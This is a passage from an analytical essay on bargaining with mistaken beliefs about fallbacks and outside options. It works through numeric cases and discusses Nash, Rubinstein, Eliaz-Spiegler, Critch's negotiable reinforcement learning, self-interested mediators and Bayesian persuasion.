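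In case C, the parties should not have made a deal, because their true fallbacks total 105 and they have only 100 to divide. Ana believes her fallback is 50, so they seem to have a surplus of 30, and she settles for 65. Relative to their true fallbacks, Ben gains 15 and Ana loses 20, which leaves them with 5 less between them. Ana's pessimism only moved money from her to Ben in cases A and B, but here it also reduces their combined total.

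No other division would have solved the problem in case C. The parties' true gains add up to the true surplus, so when that surplus is negative, every deal leaves at least one party below their true fallback, whichever bargaining rule the mediator uses. If Ana got her full 85, Ben would get 15, which he would refuse because he knows his fallback is higher. Any deal they reach will therefore leave Ana below her true fallback.

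The mediator cannot tell from the parties' reports whether the terms beat Ana's true fallback. She reports believed fallbacks of 10, 30 and 50 in the three cases, and each time the mediator can truthfully tell her that the terms beat the figure she gave. But they leave her no worse off than her true fallback only if her error is no larger than her apparent gain. The gain covers the error in case A (35 against 20), but not in case B (25 against 30) or case C (15 against 35). The mediator knows her apparent gain in each case but not her error.

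### Uncertainty and error

Ana may find out after signing a deal that she could have done better, even though she made no mistake. Suppose that without an agreement she would get either 80 or nothing. She thinks the chance of getting 80 is three in eight, so her believed fallback is 30, and the Nash solution gives her 55. Whether this is a good deal depends on the true chance of getting 80.

| | She is right | She is too pessimistic |
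|---|---|---|
| Chance of 80, as she sees it | 3 in 8 | 3 in 8 |
| True chance of 80 | 3 in 8 | 6 in 8 |
| True fallback | 30 | 60 |
| Average gain from taking 55 | 25 | −5 |
| How often 80 was available | 37.5% | 75% |

In the first column, Ana's belief is calibrated, meaning that things she considers 37.5% likely happen 37.5% of the time. She will sometimes regret the deal, but on average she gains 25 from it. In the second column, her belief is biased, and she loses 5 on average from deals like this one. She can regret a deal in either case, so one regret doesn't show whether her belief is calibrated or biased. To find out, someone would have to count how often the 80 was available across many similar negotiations.

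Being right on average is not enough for calibration. Suppose Ana's fallback is always 60, but she is equally likely to believe it is 30 or 90. She accepts 55 when she believes it is 30, and gets 60 without a deal when she believes it is 90. She averages 57.5, less than the 60 she would get by never negotiating.

### Ex ante, interim and ex post guarantees

The theory of bargaining with private information also separates guarantees by when someone checks them. Van Damme and Lang use three points in time that Holmström and Myerson distinguished in 1983. Ex ante is before the parties learn their private information, interim is when each party knows only its own, and ex post is when all the information is known. If a fallback is a gamble, we can extend ex post to the moment when the gamble's outcome is known.

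Suppose Ana's alternative is a job that will pay 60 if she gets it and nothing otherwise. She has a one in two chance of getting it. After an interview, she will know whether that chance has risen to three in four or fallen to one in four. Her fallback is worth 30 before the interview, 45 or 15 after it, and 60 or 0 once she learns whether she got the job.

- A fixed payment of 40 is individually rational ex ante, because it beats 30. It fails the interim test if the interview goes well, because Ana then expects 45 from refusing.
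- A payment of 50 passes the ex ante and interim tests. It fails ex post if she would have got the job.
- A payment of 60 passes all three.

Each later test is stricter, because a payment that beats every possible outcome also beats their average. Van Damme and Lang require the interim version because their parties already know their own fallbacks when bargaining starts.

A believed guarantee is the interim condition calculated with Ana's own probabilities. If those probabilities are calibrated, it ensures interim individual rationality, and therefore ex ante individual rationality. It does not ensure ex post individual rationality, because the mediator would then have to protect her against bad luck as well as bad terms. If her probabilities are wrong, a believed guarantee may ensure none of the three. In case B, for example, her fallback is a certain 60, so a payment of 55 does not satisfy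 any of them.

Van Damme and Lang do not need to separate believed from true guarantees, because their parties share a common prior, a single set of probabilities that the analysis treats as correct. In their model, Ana can be uncertain about Ben's fallback but not wrong about the odds. An ex post test is more demanding than an interim one, but it does not remove an error in her beliefs if she or the mediator still applies it with the wrong figures.

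The right to refuse doesn't remove the problem either. *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, by Compte and Jehiel, considers parties with a veto that lets them obtain at least their outside option in any event, and shows that this differs from an ex post participation constraint. But each party in the model knows what its outside option is worth. Ana has a veto in case B, but she has no reason to use it because she thinks the fallback she is turning down is worth 30.

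### Contracts that exploit a false forecast

In *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) study a problem in consumer contracts that is closely related to case B. In their model, a firm's customers sign a contract in one period and decide how much to consume in the next. The firm knows that the customers' tastes will change in between, but each customer thinks his tastes will stay the same with probability θ (theta). A fully sophisticated customer has θ = 0, and a fully naive one has θ = 1.

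Their introductory example is a casino. A visitor wants to play a slot machine once, and that game is worth at most $6 to him. Once he has played, he will be willing to pay up to $5 each for ten more games. The casino lets him either pay $6 per game or play the first game free, with the option of buying ten more for $49.99. A fully naive visitor expects to stop after the free game, so he chooses the second offer. After playing, he buys the other ten games for $49.99.

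Eliaz and Spiegler call a contract exploitative if the customer ends up paying more for what he actually consumes than it was worth to him when he signed. He still has to be willing to sign, so the contract must satisfy this participation condition:

θ × (net value if his tastes stay the same) + (1 − θ) × (net value if they change) ≥ 0

The customer gets zero if he doesn't sign. In an exploitative contract, the second net value is negative, so he signs only if the first is positive. The first is in effect a gift that he expects but that the firm believes he will never collect. If the ten extra games are worth nothing to the casino visitor when he arrives, the promotion is worth $6 to him if he stops after one game and −$43.99 if he does not. He will accept it if he is at least 88% sure that he will stop. A fully sophisticated customer puts no weight on the gift, so he never signs an exploitative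 contract.

The participation condition guarantees only that the customer believes he will do at least as well by signing as by refusing, and every exploitative contract satisfies it. Eliaz and Spiegler find that the firm's profit rises with the customer's naivety, while the customer's welfare, judged by his tastes at signing, falls or stays the same. They also cite a 1999 study in which Ausubel compared two credit card offers with the same interest rate after the introductory period. More people accepted an introductory rate of 4.9% for six months than one of 6.9% for nine months. Based on their later borrowing, most of those who accepted the first offer would have been better off with the second.

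Ana's case differs from the casino visitor's in three ways. The visitor knows what he gets by not signing, but he is wrong about his future tastes and therefore about what the contract will be worth to him. Ana knows what her deal is worth and is wrong about what she gives up by accepting it. The casino also designs its offer around the customer's mistake, whereas Ana's mediator applies the same formula to everyone and may not know she is mistaken. Finally, because the visitor's tastes change, it is not clear which tastes should measure his welfare, and Eliaz and Spiegler note that a more naive customer may even do better by his later tastes. Ana's 55 and 60 are amounts of money, and she prefers the larger one throughout.

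The exploitation comes from the difference in beliefs, which is the part of the model that resembles Ana's case, and it does not require changing tastes. Eliaz and Spiegler discuss a variant in which the customer evaluates each outcome by the tastes he will have at the time but is still wrong about the probabilities. Exploitative contracts remain possible. If the customer's tastes change but the firm agrees with him about the probabilities, the firm offers everyone the same contract and exploits nobody.

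We can't tell from a contract's terms, or from a borrower paying a penalty under it, whether the borrower made a mistake. In the model in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), borrowers' patience varies at random from one period to the next, and those who become impatient can take their money early on worse terms. This pattern appears both when borrowers overestimate how patient they will be and when they judge the odds correctly. In the second case, a regulator bound by the same constraints as the lenders could not make them better off.

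### One policy for principals who disagree

Some work on shared machines judges a machine's behavior by each party's own beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how a machine should act for two principals who have different goals and different beliefs. Before the machine starts, the principals choose its policy, a rule for what to do after any sequence of observations. Critch looks for policies that are Pareto optimal given each principal's own beliefs, meaning that no other policy would look better to one principal without looking worse to the other.

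He proves that after a series of observations, such a policy must choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights of the two principals. P₁ is the probability of the observations so far under the first principal's beliefs, and E₁ is the utility that this principal would now expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for the second principal. If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the relative weights never shift. Otherwise, the machine gives more and more weight to the goals of whichever principal better predicted its observations.

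*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A machine that kept their weights fixed could not give both an expected 27.

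The two expectations add up to 54, but one cake can't give Alice and Bob more than 40 in total. Under the bet, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing. If the true chance of red is p, Alice's true expectation is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p). For both to do at least as well as with half a cake, p would have to be at least two thirds and also at most one third. So whatever p is, at least one of them has a lower true expectation than with an equal split.

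Suppose Alice and Bob would each get half the cake if they had no robot, an assumption Critch and Russell do not make. Their fallbacks are then 20 each. The bet passes the believed guarantee by 7 for both of them, but the true guarantee must fail for at least one of them. As in case C, the agreement's total is too small to cover both fallbacks, and false beliefs hide this.

With repeated observations, the principal with worse beliefs can lose nearly all influence. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.5. Her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.6 with each observation, so after all ten her weight is about 110 times his. Bob's loss grows with the evidence against him, whereas Ana, in the money case, loses half of her error once.

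Critch states that Pareto optimality is not enough for an agreement, since a policy that serves the first principal and ignores the second is also Pareto optimal. His theorem does not account for fallbacks, and he lists this as the first problem for later work. He defines a fallback as what a player expects to get if the other does not cooperate, so adding a fallback condition would give the principals a guarantee based on their beliefs. He also notes that players might exaggerate their fallbacks to obtain more weight. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent on these principles and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

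For this standard, Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already changed their own as far as they wish to. Alice has heard that Bob expects a green cake and still expects a red one. In case B, nobody, including the mediator, has told Ana that her fallback may be 60. If Ben or the mediator has good evidence of this, Critch's assumption does not hold, and Ana might give up her belief of 30 if they told her. Critch himself calls the assumption unrealistic when one player has seen things that the other has not.

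### Is consent enough?

One might reply that a guarantee can never mean more than this, because people can act only on their beliefs. A mediator who replaced Ana's estimate of her fallback with its own would also be relying on a belief, possibly a worse one. On this view, if Ana understands the terms, is free to refuse them and prefers them to what she expects elsewhere, she has all the protection anyone can offer, and she bears the risk of later disappointment.

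This has some merit. It fits Alice and Bob well if they have shared what they know and nobody else has better evidence about the cake. Neither could complain that the other took advantage of a mistake, since each thought the other was mistaken. It also fits the calibrated Ana who takes 55 and then learns that the 80 was available.

But if the guarantee means only that each party consents, it adds nothing to their consent. Ana accepts terms only if she believes they are at least as good as her fallback, so every deal she signs satisfies the believed guarantee, whether or not a mediator has checked it.

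Under the consent standard, mistaken beliefs also count in an agreement's favour. In case A, Ana's pessimism raises her apparent gain from 25 to 35 but lowers her true gain from 25 to 15. If Alice and Bob were each 99% sure of their colour instead of 90%, each would expect 29.7 from the bet instead of 27, but there would still be only one cake. An agreement looks better by this standard the further apart the parties' beliefs are, although at least one party must then be further from the truth. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that if the firm and customer in their model could bet directly on the customer's future tastes, they would want to make infinite bets.

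The harder part of the objection is who decides that a belief is false. Kőszegi (2014), in *Behavioral Contract Theory*, observes that research on exploitative contracts can make claims about welfare because it treats the difference between the parties' beliefs as a consumer's mistake. That assumption needs justification. Eliaz and Spiegler admit that their choice to trust the firm's forecast doesn't affect the optimal contracts and matters only for judging welfare. They defend it by arguing that firms employ marketing experts who know customers' changing tastes better than some of the customers do. Chatterjee and Garrett also measure welfare by the better-informed side's beliefs, in their case the lenders', because a lender meets many similar borrowers.

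Fallbacks are often easier to check than tastes. If a mediator has records showing that a hundred people in Ana's position received an average of 60 after refusing, it has a reason beyond its own opinion to doubt her estimate of 30. Without such evidence, it can honestly promise only that the terms beat her estimate. That promise is useful, but whether the agreement leaves her worse off depends on her actual fallback. In case B it does, even though she consented. Some ways of protecting her don't require the mediator to overrule her.

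Ana's consent also reflects only what she believed when she signed. If she learns the day after signing for 55 that her fallback is 60, she no longer prefers the deal, and anyone who relies on her consent has to explain why her earlier beliefs should count for more than her current ones. Critch and Russell see the same difficulty in their own scheme, which works only if the principals are still willing to honour the contract after they know who has won the bets. If Ana can still leave in case B, she will, and Ben will fall from 45 to his fallback of 20. Had she known her fallback before signing, she would have signed for 70 and left him 30.

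## Fallbacks that matter only if someone walks out

So far, Ana's fallback has been whatever she gets without an agreement, however the talks fail. But a union on strike has two fallbacks. While the strike goes on, its members live on strike pay and can still settle at any time. They can also quit and take other jobs, which ends the bargaining for good. A mediator who measured the members' gains relative to the value of those other jobs would set different terms from one who measured them relative to strike pay, even if each knew both figures exactly.

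*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects the Nash solution to models in which the parties take turns making offers. The parties want to agree because they are impatient in one model, and because the talks might break down if they delay in the other. As these pressures become very weak, the terms in both models approach a Nash solution, but with different disagreement points.

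Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, separate three ways in which parties can fail to agree:

- The talks drag on for ever, and each party gets only what it receives in the meantime.
- An outside event ends the talks, and each party gets a breakdown payoff.
- One party leaves, and each takes its best opportunity elsewhere.

The disagreement point is the parties' payoffs during the impasse if they agree mainly because they are impatient, and their breakdown payoffs if they agree mainly because they risk a forced breakdown. In the second case, "fallback plus half the surplus" applies as before.

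When the parties want to avoid both delay and a breakdown, the breakdown payoffs count in part. Suppose Ana and Ben get nothing during an impasse, and 30 and 20 after a forced breakdown. If the chance of a breakdown in a short interval equals the fraction of its value that money loses over that interval, half of each breakdown payoff counts. The disagreement point is then 15 and 10, and Ana gets 52.5. If she believes her breakdown payoff is 10, she gets 47.5, so an error of 20 costs her 5, instead of the 10 it would cost if breakdown payoffs counted in full.

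Under the outside option principle, what a party could get by leaving affects the terms only if it exceeds what the party would get by staying. This outside option is not part of the disagreement point. The principle follows from how the parties make and refuse offers.

### Alternating offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money until one accepts the other's offer. Ana makes an offer, and Ben either accepts it or makes a counter-offer one period later. The parties have no deadline, past offers don't bind them, and they receive nothing until they agree. Each period of delay multiplies the value of the money by δ (delta), a number below 1. If δ is 0.9, 100 units received one period from now are worth 90 today.

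Only credible threats affect the outcome in the model. Ben could announce that he will refuse anything below 90, but if Ana offers him 48 and he would get only 47 by refusing, he has no reason to carry out the threat. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats by requiring each party's plan to be in that party's interest at every point the talks could reach.

Binmore and his co-authors give a proof by Shaked and Sutton that the model has only one such equilibrium. The proof is simple when Ana and Ben are equally patient. Let M be the most that the party making an offer could get in any equilibrium, and m the least.

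1. A party that refuses an offer makes the next one, which will bring it at most M. That is worth δM today, so it will accept anything above δM now. The proposer can therefore secure almost 100 − δM, which means that m is at least 100 − δM.
2. A party that refuses will also get at least m from its own offer, which is worth δm today. It will not accept less than this, so M is at most 100 − δm.
3. Putting the first result into the second gives M ≤ 100 − δ(100 − δM), which simplifies to M ≤ 100/(1 + δ). Putting the second into the first gives m ≥ 100/(1 + δ). Since m cannot be larger than M, both must equal 100/(1 + δ).

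The parties agree at once. If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 and the other party gets 47.4. If δ is 0.99, the shares are 50.3 and 49.7. As the parties become more patient, or the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and each share approaches 50. An equal split is the Nash solution when the disagreement point is zero for both, which is what they receive during an impasse.

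Suppose a party can leave after refusing an offer. Ana can leave for w and Ben for 20. When Ben makes an offer, Ana can accept it, leave for w, or stay and make a counter-offer. If δ is 0.9, the counter-offer is worth 47.4 to her. If w is 30, leaving is worse for her than staying, so Ben can ignore a threat to leave. He offers 47.4, as he would if she had nowhere to go.

If w is 60, Ana would leave rather than accept 47.4, so Ben has to offer her 60, but no more. When it is Ana's turn to propose, Ben knows that refusing will get him only 40 next period, which is worth 36 today, so she can keep 64. As the parties become more patient, her 64 also falls to 60. Patient and equal parties therefore agree to give Ana the larger of 50 and w, as long as this leaves Ben at least his 20.

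These results depend on the rules about leaving. In the model above, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore and his co-authors report that Shaked changed this rule in 1987 to let a party leave after the other side refused its offer. He had in mind markets in which traders close deals quickly by telephone. A trader can then present an offer as final, and the model has several equilibria. The other side believes the threat in only some of them.

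The principle's prediction can also be just one of many possible outcomes when leaving means dealing with someone else. In Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, a seller can trade with either of two buyers, one of whom values the good more highly. The principle predicts that the seller will trade with the high-value buyer at half that buyer's value, or at the other buyer's value if that is higher. Abreu and Manea find support for this when behaviour depends only on the current situation. If behaviour can also depend on the history of the talks, the price can be anywhere from half the high value to all of it, and costly delay is possible.

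*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a worker who brings an outside offer to an employer, and its range of outcomes is similarly wide. If both sides are patient enough, any wage between the outside offer and the entire net surplus can be an equilibrium. The rule "the larger of 50 and w" is therefore specific to face-to-face bargaining with fixed alternatives, which is the setting assumed below.

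### The three cases with an exit

Suppose now that, in the three cases from the previous section, Ana gets her fallback only if she leaves, and both parties get nothing during an impasse. She decides whether to leave based on what she believes her fallback is, so she receives the larger of that amount and 50.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true fallback | 30 | 60 | 85 |
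| Ana's believed fallback | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Ana receives | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| With a correct belief | 50 | 60 | 85, by leaving |
| Cost of her error | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Cost of the same error when the fallback is the disagreement point | 10 | 15 | 20 |

In case A, Ana's mistake makes no difference, because she would not leave an even split for either 10 or 30. In case B, she settles for 50 when she could have obtained 60 by leaving or threatening to leave, so she gets 10 less than her true fallback guarantees. In case C, she ends up 35 below her true fallback.

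When the fallback is the disagreement point, a small error lowers Ana's payoff a little, but her half of the surplus still leaves her with at least her true fallback. When the fallback is an exit worth more than 50, a correct belief gives her exactly what the exit is worth, so any underestimate leaves her with less. If she can leave for 60 but thinks she can leave for 59, she gets 59. The equal-gains formula would have given her 69.5.

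If her true fallback is 50 or less, pessimism cannot hurt her. If it is above 50, she loses either the amount of her error or the excess of her true fallback over 50, whichever is smaller. An error about an exit therefore either does her no harm or breaks the guarantee that she gets at least her true fallback.

The party that needs protection is now the one with good alternatives, because it has to know exactly how good they are. A party with poor alternatives is safe even if it knows nothing about them.

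Optimism also works differently. If Ana can leave for 30 but believes she can leave for 45, nothing changes. If she believes she can leave for 70, Ben has to give her 70 to keep her. Between 50 and 80, she gains a full unit for each unit she adds to her estimate, instead of half a unit. If she believes she can leave for more than 80, there is no deal, as before.

As a result, random errors in a party's belief about its fallback no longer average out. Suppose Ana's true fallback is 50 and she is equally likely to believe it is 40 or 60. If she believes 40, she still receives 50, the same as with a correct belief. If she believes 60, she receives 60, and the extra 10 comes out of Ben's share. Her average is therefore 55.

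A mediator who wants to reproduce what the parties would agree to on their own therefore needs two figures from each of them: what they receive while talks are stalled, and what they could get by leaving. An error about the first still changes a party's share by half the size of the error when nobody's exit is good enough to matter. But a party can observe what it receives during an impasse, whereas it may learn what its exit is worth only after leaving, or never if it signs.

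### Experiments with exits

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle against the common practice of using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in the Nash solution. If Ana could leave for 40 and Ben for nothing, the common practice would predict 70 for Ana, while the principle would predict 50. If she could leave for 60, the common practice would predict 80 and the principle 60. They found that the principle performed well compared with the common practice. This supports treating an exit as a limit on the terms instead of a starting point, though the principle may not describe every bargain accurately.

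In Anbarci and Feltovich's second experiment, fallbacks also had a stronger effect when they were worth more than half the money. But smaller fallbacks had some effect too, while the principle predicts that exit options of that size would have none. The experiment was not a direct test, because all the fallbacks were payoffs for failing to agree rather than for walking out.

A later experiment found that the option to leave can matter even when it pays too little to change the standard model's prediction. In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, by Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), subjects made alternating offers over a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. The standard model gives the first proposer about 53% of it. In some treatments, either player could leave, and each then received a third of the sum.

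Some treatments also included robot players that demanded 70% and never accepted less. Subjects knew how common the robots were but not whether they were facing one. In theory, a human player can then gain by making the same demand, because the other player may take them for a robot and give in. An exit worth a third of the sum removes this incentive, because a player who thinks the other is a robot will leave for 33% instead of accepting 30%.

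With robots present, the option to leave sharply reduced delay and imitation of the robots' demand. Without robots, it still reduced delay but had no measurable effect on imitation. Subjects also left more often than the theory predicts, and some gave up money by leaving instead of accepting an unequal offer. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this largely to a concern for fairness. The extra departures cancelled the benefit of faster agreements, so the option to leave did not make bargaining more efficient.

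These results qualify the claim that Ana's error in case A is harmless. Suppose Ben insists on 75, and Ana comes to believe he will never accept less. If she knew she could get 30 by leaving, she would leave rather than take the remaining 25. But she thinks leaving would get her only 10, so she accepts 25, which is 5 less than her true fallback. Ben also has more reason to pose as stubborn if he knows that she undervalues her exit. An exit too poor to affect the terms between two reasonable bargainers may still protect Ana from an unreasonable one, but only if she knows what it is worth.

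### Whose belief counts

Ana's exit affects the terms through her decision to leave or stay, which she bases on what she believes leaving is worth. Ben's offer depends on what he thinks she will accept, so he needs to know her belief. Knowing the true value of her exit helps him only if he can infer something about her belief from it.

The table shows what Ana receives in case B, where she is too pessimistic, and in a case where she is too optimistic. Ben's fallback is 20 in both cases, and Ana assumes that he shares her estimate of her fallback.

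| What Ben thinks | Ana can leave for 60 but believes 30 | Ana can leave for 30 but believes 70 |
|---|---|---|
| He shares her mistake | 50 | 70 |
| He knows the truth and knows that she is wrong | 50 | 70 |
| He knows the truth and thinks she knows it too | 60 if he makes the first offer, 50 if she does | 30, because she leaves |

In case B, Ana gets 50 whether Ben shares her mistake or recognises it. If he knows that she could leave for 60 but doesn't realise it, he still has no need to offer her more than 50, and he gains 10 by saying nothing. His knowledge may affect how one judges his conduct.

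If Ben wrongly assumes that Ana knows her own exit, he may offer her 60 to keep her, and his mistake would protect her. But if she speaks first, she will ask for about half, and he will gladly accept.

Ana's optimism is more dangerous when Ben mistakes it for a bluff. If he knows she sincerely believes she can leave for 70, he will give her 70, because that still leaves him 30. If he thinks she knows her exit is worth only 30, he will dismiss her demand and offer her about 50. She will then walk out, and she will get 30 and Ben 20. Ben would benefit from correcting her, but he would also benefit from belittling her exit if it really were worth 70, so she has little reason to believe him.

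### When the parties openly disagree

Ana and Ben may also know that they disagree. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Yildiz studies parties who know each other's beliefs but still hold different ones. In his main model, the beliefs are about who will get to make the offers, not about fallbacks. Making an offer is valuable because the other side can refuse only by accepting a delay that hurts it. Yildiz calls the parties optimistic if their estimates of their own chances of making the next offer add up to more than 1. This definition compares their beliefs with each other and not with the truth, which does not affect how they act until they learn it.

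Suppose two parties can divide 100 units today, 60 next period, and nothing after that, and each is certain that it will be the one making the offer next period. Whoever makes that offer can take all 60, since the other would get nothing by refusing. Each party therefore expects 60 from waiting and will not accept less today. That would take 120 units, but they have only 100, so they do not agree.

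Yildiz shows that more rounds of this can mean less delay. Suppose the money keeps losing 40% of its value each period, there are now four dates on which to agree, and each party is always certain that it will make every remaining offer.

- On the fourth date, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
- On the third date, each party wants at least 60% of what is left, so they do not agree.
- On the second date, they know that refusing means waiting two periods. Taking everything then is worth 36% of the money now, so the party making the offer gives the other 36% and keeps 64%.
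- On the first date, each expects to get that 64% next period, which is worth 38.4 units today. Together they want 76.8, so they can divide the 100 at once.

Each party is as optimistic as before about making the next offer, but it has less to gain from making it because the other party is optimistic about later dates. Yildiz proves more generally that if the parties will remain sufficiently optimistic for long enough, and both know this, they agree immediately. The result requires that they do not expect to revise their beliefs sharply, because if each expects the other to discover its mistake soon, both have a reason to wait.

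Yildiz extends the analysis to beliefs about an exit. In his example, one party is sure it will have a valuable exit at each date, and the other is sure the exit is worthless. Both learn its value for a given date when that date arrives. Suppose Ana is sure her exit is worth 80, Ben is sure it is worth nothing, and Ben has no exit. They have one more date on which to agree, each is equally likely to make the offer then, and waiting costs 10%. Ana expects 100 if she makes the offer and 80 if Ben does, an average of 90, which is worth 81 today. Ben expects 100 if he makes the offer and nothing if Ana does, an average of 50, which is worth 45 today. Together they want 126, more than the 100 available, so they wait. If the talks could last long enough, they would end on the first date, either because the parties agreed or because Ana left.

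Disagreement about the chance of a forced breakdown is less harmful. Yildiz studies a variant in which both parties get nothing if the talks break down, and finds that they agree at once no matter how much they disagree about that chance, even if the talks can last only a short time.

Longer talks do not help if both parties overestimate exits that they intend to take. Suppose neither has an outside option today, but each is sure that next period it will have one worth 60 and the other will have none. If waiting a period reduces the value of a payoff by 10%, each wants at least 54 today, which adds up to 108, so they do not agree. The prospect of further rounds cannot lower these demands, because a party doesn't need the other's consent to leave. Next period, at least one of them will find that its exit is worth less than it thought.

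## What a mediator with its own preferences can gain

So far, the mediator has had no stake in the outcome. But a mediator might be Ben's friend, take a share of the money as its fee, or earn a reward for every agreement, and it would then have a reason to care what Ana believes.

The fallbacks again form the disagreement point. Ana and Ben have 100 units to divide, and their true fallbacks are 30 and 20. How much a mediator can gain depends on whether it controls only what Ana believes or also controls the terms.

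### Control over beliefs and control over terms

Suppose the mediator favours Ben but must apply the Nash solution to the reported fallbacks, perhaps because both parties can check its arithmetic. It can help Ben only by lowering Ana's reported fallback. Each unit it takes off her estimate gives Ben half a unit more, just as an innocent error would. If it convinces her that she would get nothing without an agreement, the believed surplus is 80 and she receives 40. That is 15 less than she would get by reporting her true fallback, but still 10 more than the fallback itself.

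She is safe only because her true fallback is fairly low. If it were 60 and the mediator convinced her it was 0, she would still receive 40, which is 20 less than she could get by refusing.

Suppose the mediator can choose any agreement that gives each party at least what it believes its fallback is worth. If Ana knows her fallback is worth 30, the mediator can give her as little as 30 and Ben 70. If she wrongly believes it is worth 10, the mediator can give her 10 and Ben 90. Ben then gains the full 20 by which Ana underestimates her fallback, and she ends up 20 below its true value.

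| Ana believes | Ana receives under the Nash solution | Least a free mediator can give her |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (correct) | 55 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 |

A free mediator can take away Ana's half of the surplus, so even a small error can leave her below her true fallback. In this example, if she believes her fallback is worth 10, a free mediator may leave her with only 10. Correcting her belief would raise that to 30. Holding the mediator to the Nash solution would help her more, raising it to 45 even if she remained mistaken.

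A mediator that must use the weighted Nash solution but can choose the weights is almost as free as one that can choose any deal both parties would accept. As Ana's weight approaches 0, her share approaches what she believes her fallback is worth.

In practice, Ana might refuse 10 even if she thought she could get no more elsewhere. Some subjects in the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues gave up money by leaving rather than accept an unequal offer. The figures in the last column are therefore limits, and a mediator that wants her to sign would probably have to leave her something more.

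### A mediator that takes a fee

A mediator that wants money for itself can charge at most what is left after each party gets what it believes its fallback is worth. If Ana and Ben are dividing 100 and correctly believe their fallbacks are worth 30 and 20, the largest fee is 50. If Ana wrongly believes hers is worth 10, the largest fee rises to 70. Ana then gets 10 and Ben gets 20, a total of 30, which is less than the 50 they would get by walking away. Both accept because each gets as much as it expects to get without a deal.

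In general, the largest fee is the true surplus plus both parties' errors. Equal errors cancel under the Nash solution, but both count towards the fee. If Ana and Ben each underestimate their disagreement point by 10, a mediator could charge them 70 instead of 50. A mediator that takes a fee therefore wants both of them to be pessimistic, whereas one that favours Ben wants only Ana to be.

A mediator's fee can leave Ana worse off than no agreement, even if the mediator divides the rest by the Nash solution. If the fee is F and Ana believes her fallback is 10, she receives 10 + (70 − F)/2, or 45 − F/2. This is less than her true fallback of 30 when F is more than 30. A fee of 40 would leave her with 25 and Ben with 35. With correct beliefs, the same fee would leave her with 35 and Ben with 25, and both would do better than their fallbacks.

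A fee that depends on results doesn't solve the problem if the mediator measures the results from the parties' reports. A mediator that takes a tenth of the reported gains would earn 5 if Ana knew her fallback and 7 if she believed it was 10, even though the true surplus is the same in both cases.

### A mediator that earns a reward for each agreement

A mediator who gets a fixed reward for each agreement has no direct interest in its terms. If Ana and Ben know their fallbacks and have 50 units to gain, they will agree anyway, and the mediator has no reason to mislead them.

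If both parties are too optimistic about their fallbacks, the mediator wants roughly what they would want if they knew the truth. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 units, and Ana believes her fallback is worth 60 while Ben believes his is worth 50. Together they think they need 110, so they reach no deal and get their true fallbacks of 30 and 20. To get a deal, the mediator has to lower their combined estimates by more than 10. If it lowers Ana's estimate by 12, she gets 49 and Ben gets 51. If it lowers Ben's by 12 instead, she gets 61 and he gets 39. Both deals are far better for each party than no deal, but each party's share differs by 12 units between them. The mediator will work on whichever party is easier to persuade, so it can favour the more stubborn one even if it doesn't care about the terms.

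The mediator's interest conflicts with the parties' when they have nothing to gain from agreeing. If Ana's true fallback is 85 and Ben's is 20, they should part without a deal, and the mediator would get no reward. If it persuades Ana that her fallback is 75, they settle on 77.5 and 22.5. Ana loses 7.5, Ben gains 2.5, and the mediator gets its reward. A mediator could also appear even-handed while lowering both parties' estimates. If their true fallbacks are 60 and 50, and it lowers each estimate by 10, they settle on 55 and 45 and lose 5 each.

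### When a mediator can change a belief

These examples assume that Ana believes what the mediator tells her. A credulous principal does, so the mediator can choose the figure that suits it. A Bayesian principal updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and takes into account the mediator's reasons for telling her something. If she knows that the mediator favours Ben and would call her fallback poor regardless of its true value, she learns nothing from the statement and ignores it.

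Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a biased mediator can have considerable influence over a Bayesian principal. In their model, a sender decides what information to produce about something that neither side knows, and a receiver sees the result and acts on it. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes this kind of influence, which changes only what the receiver knows, from paying people to act differently or making an action easier for them.

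In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its full outcome. The judge never convicts if there is no investigation, and she convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always reveals the truth.

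The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 if he is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the result points to guilt, the defendant is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

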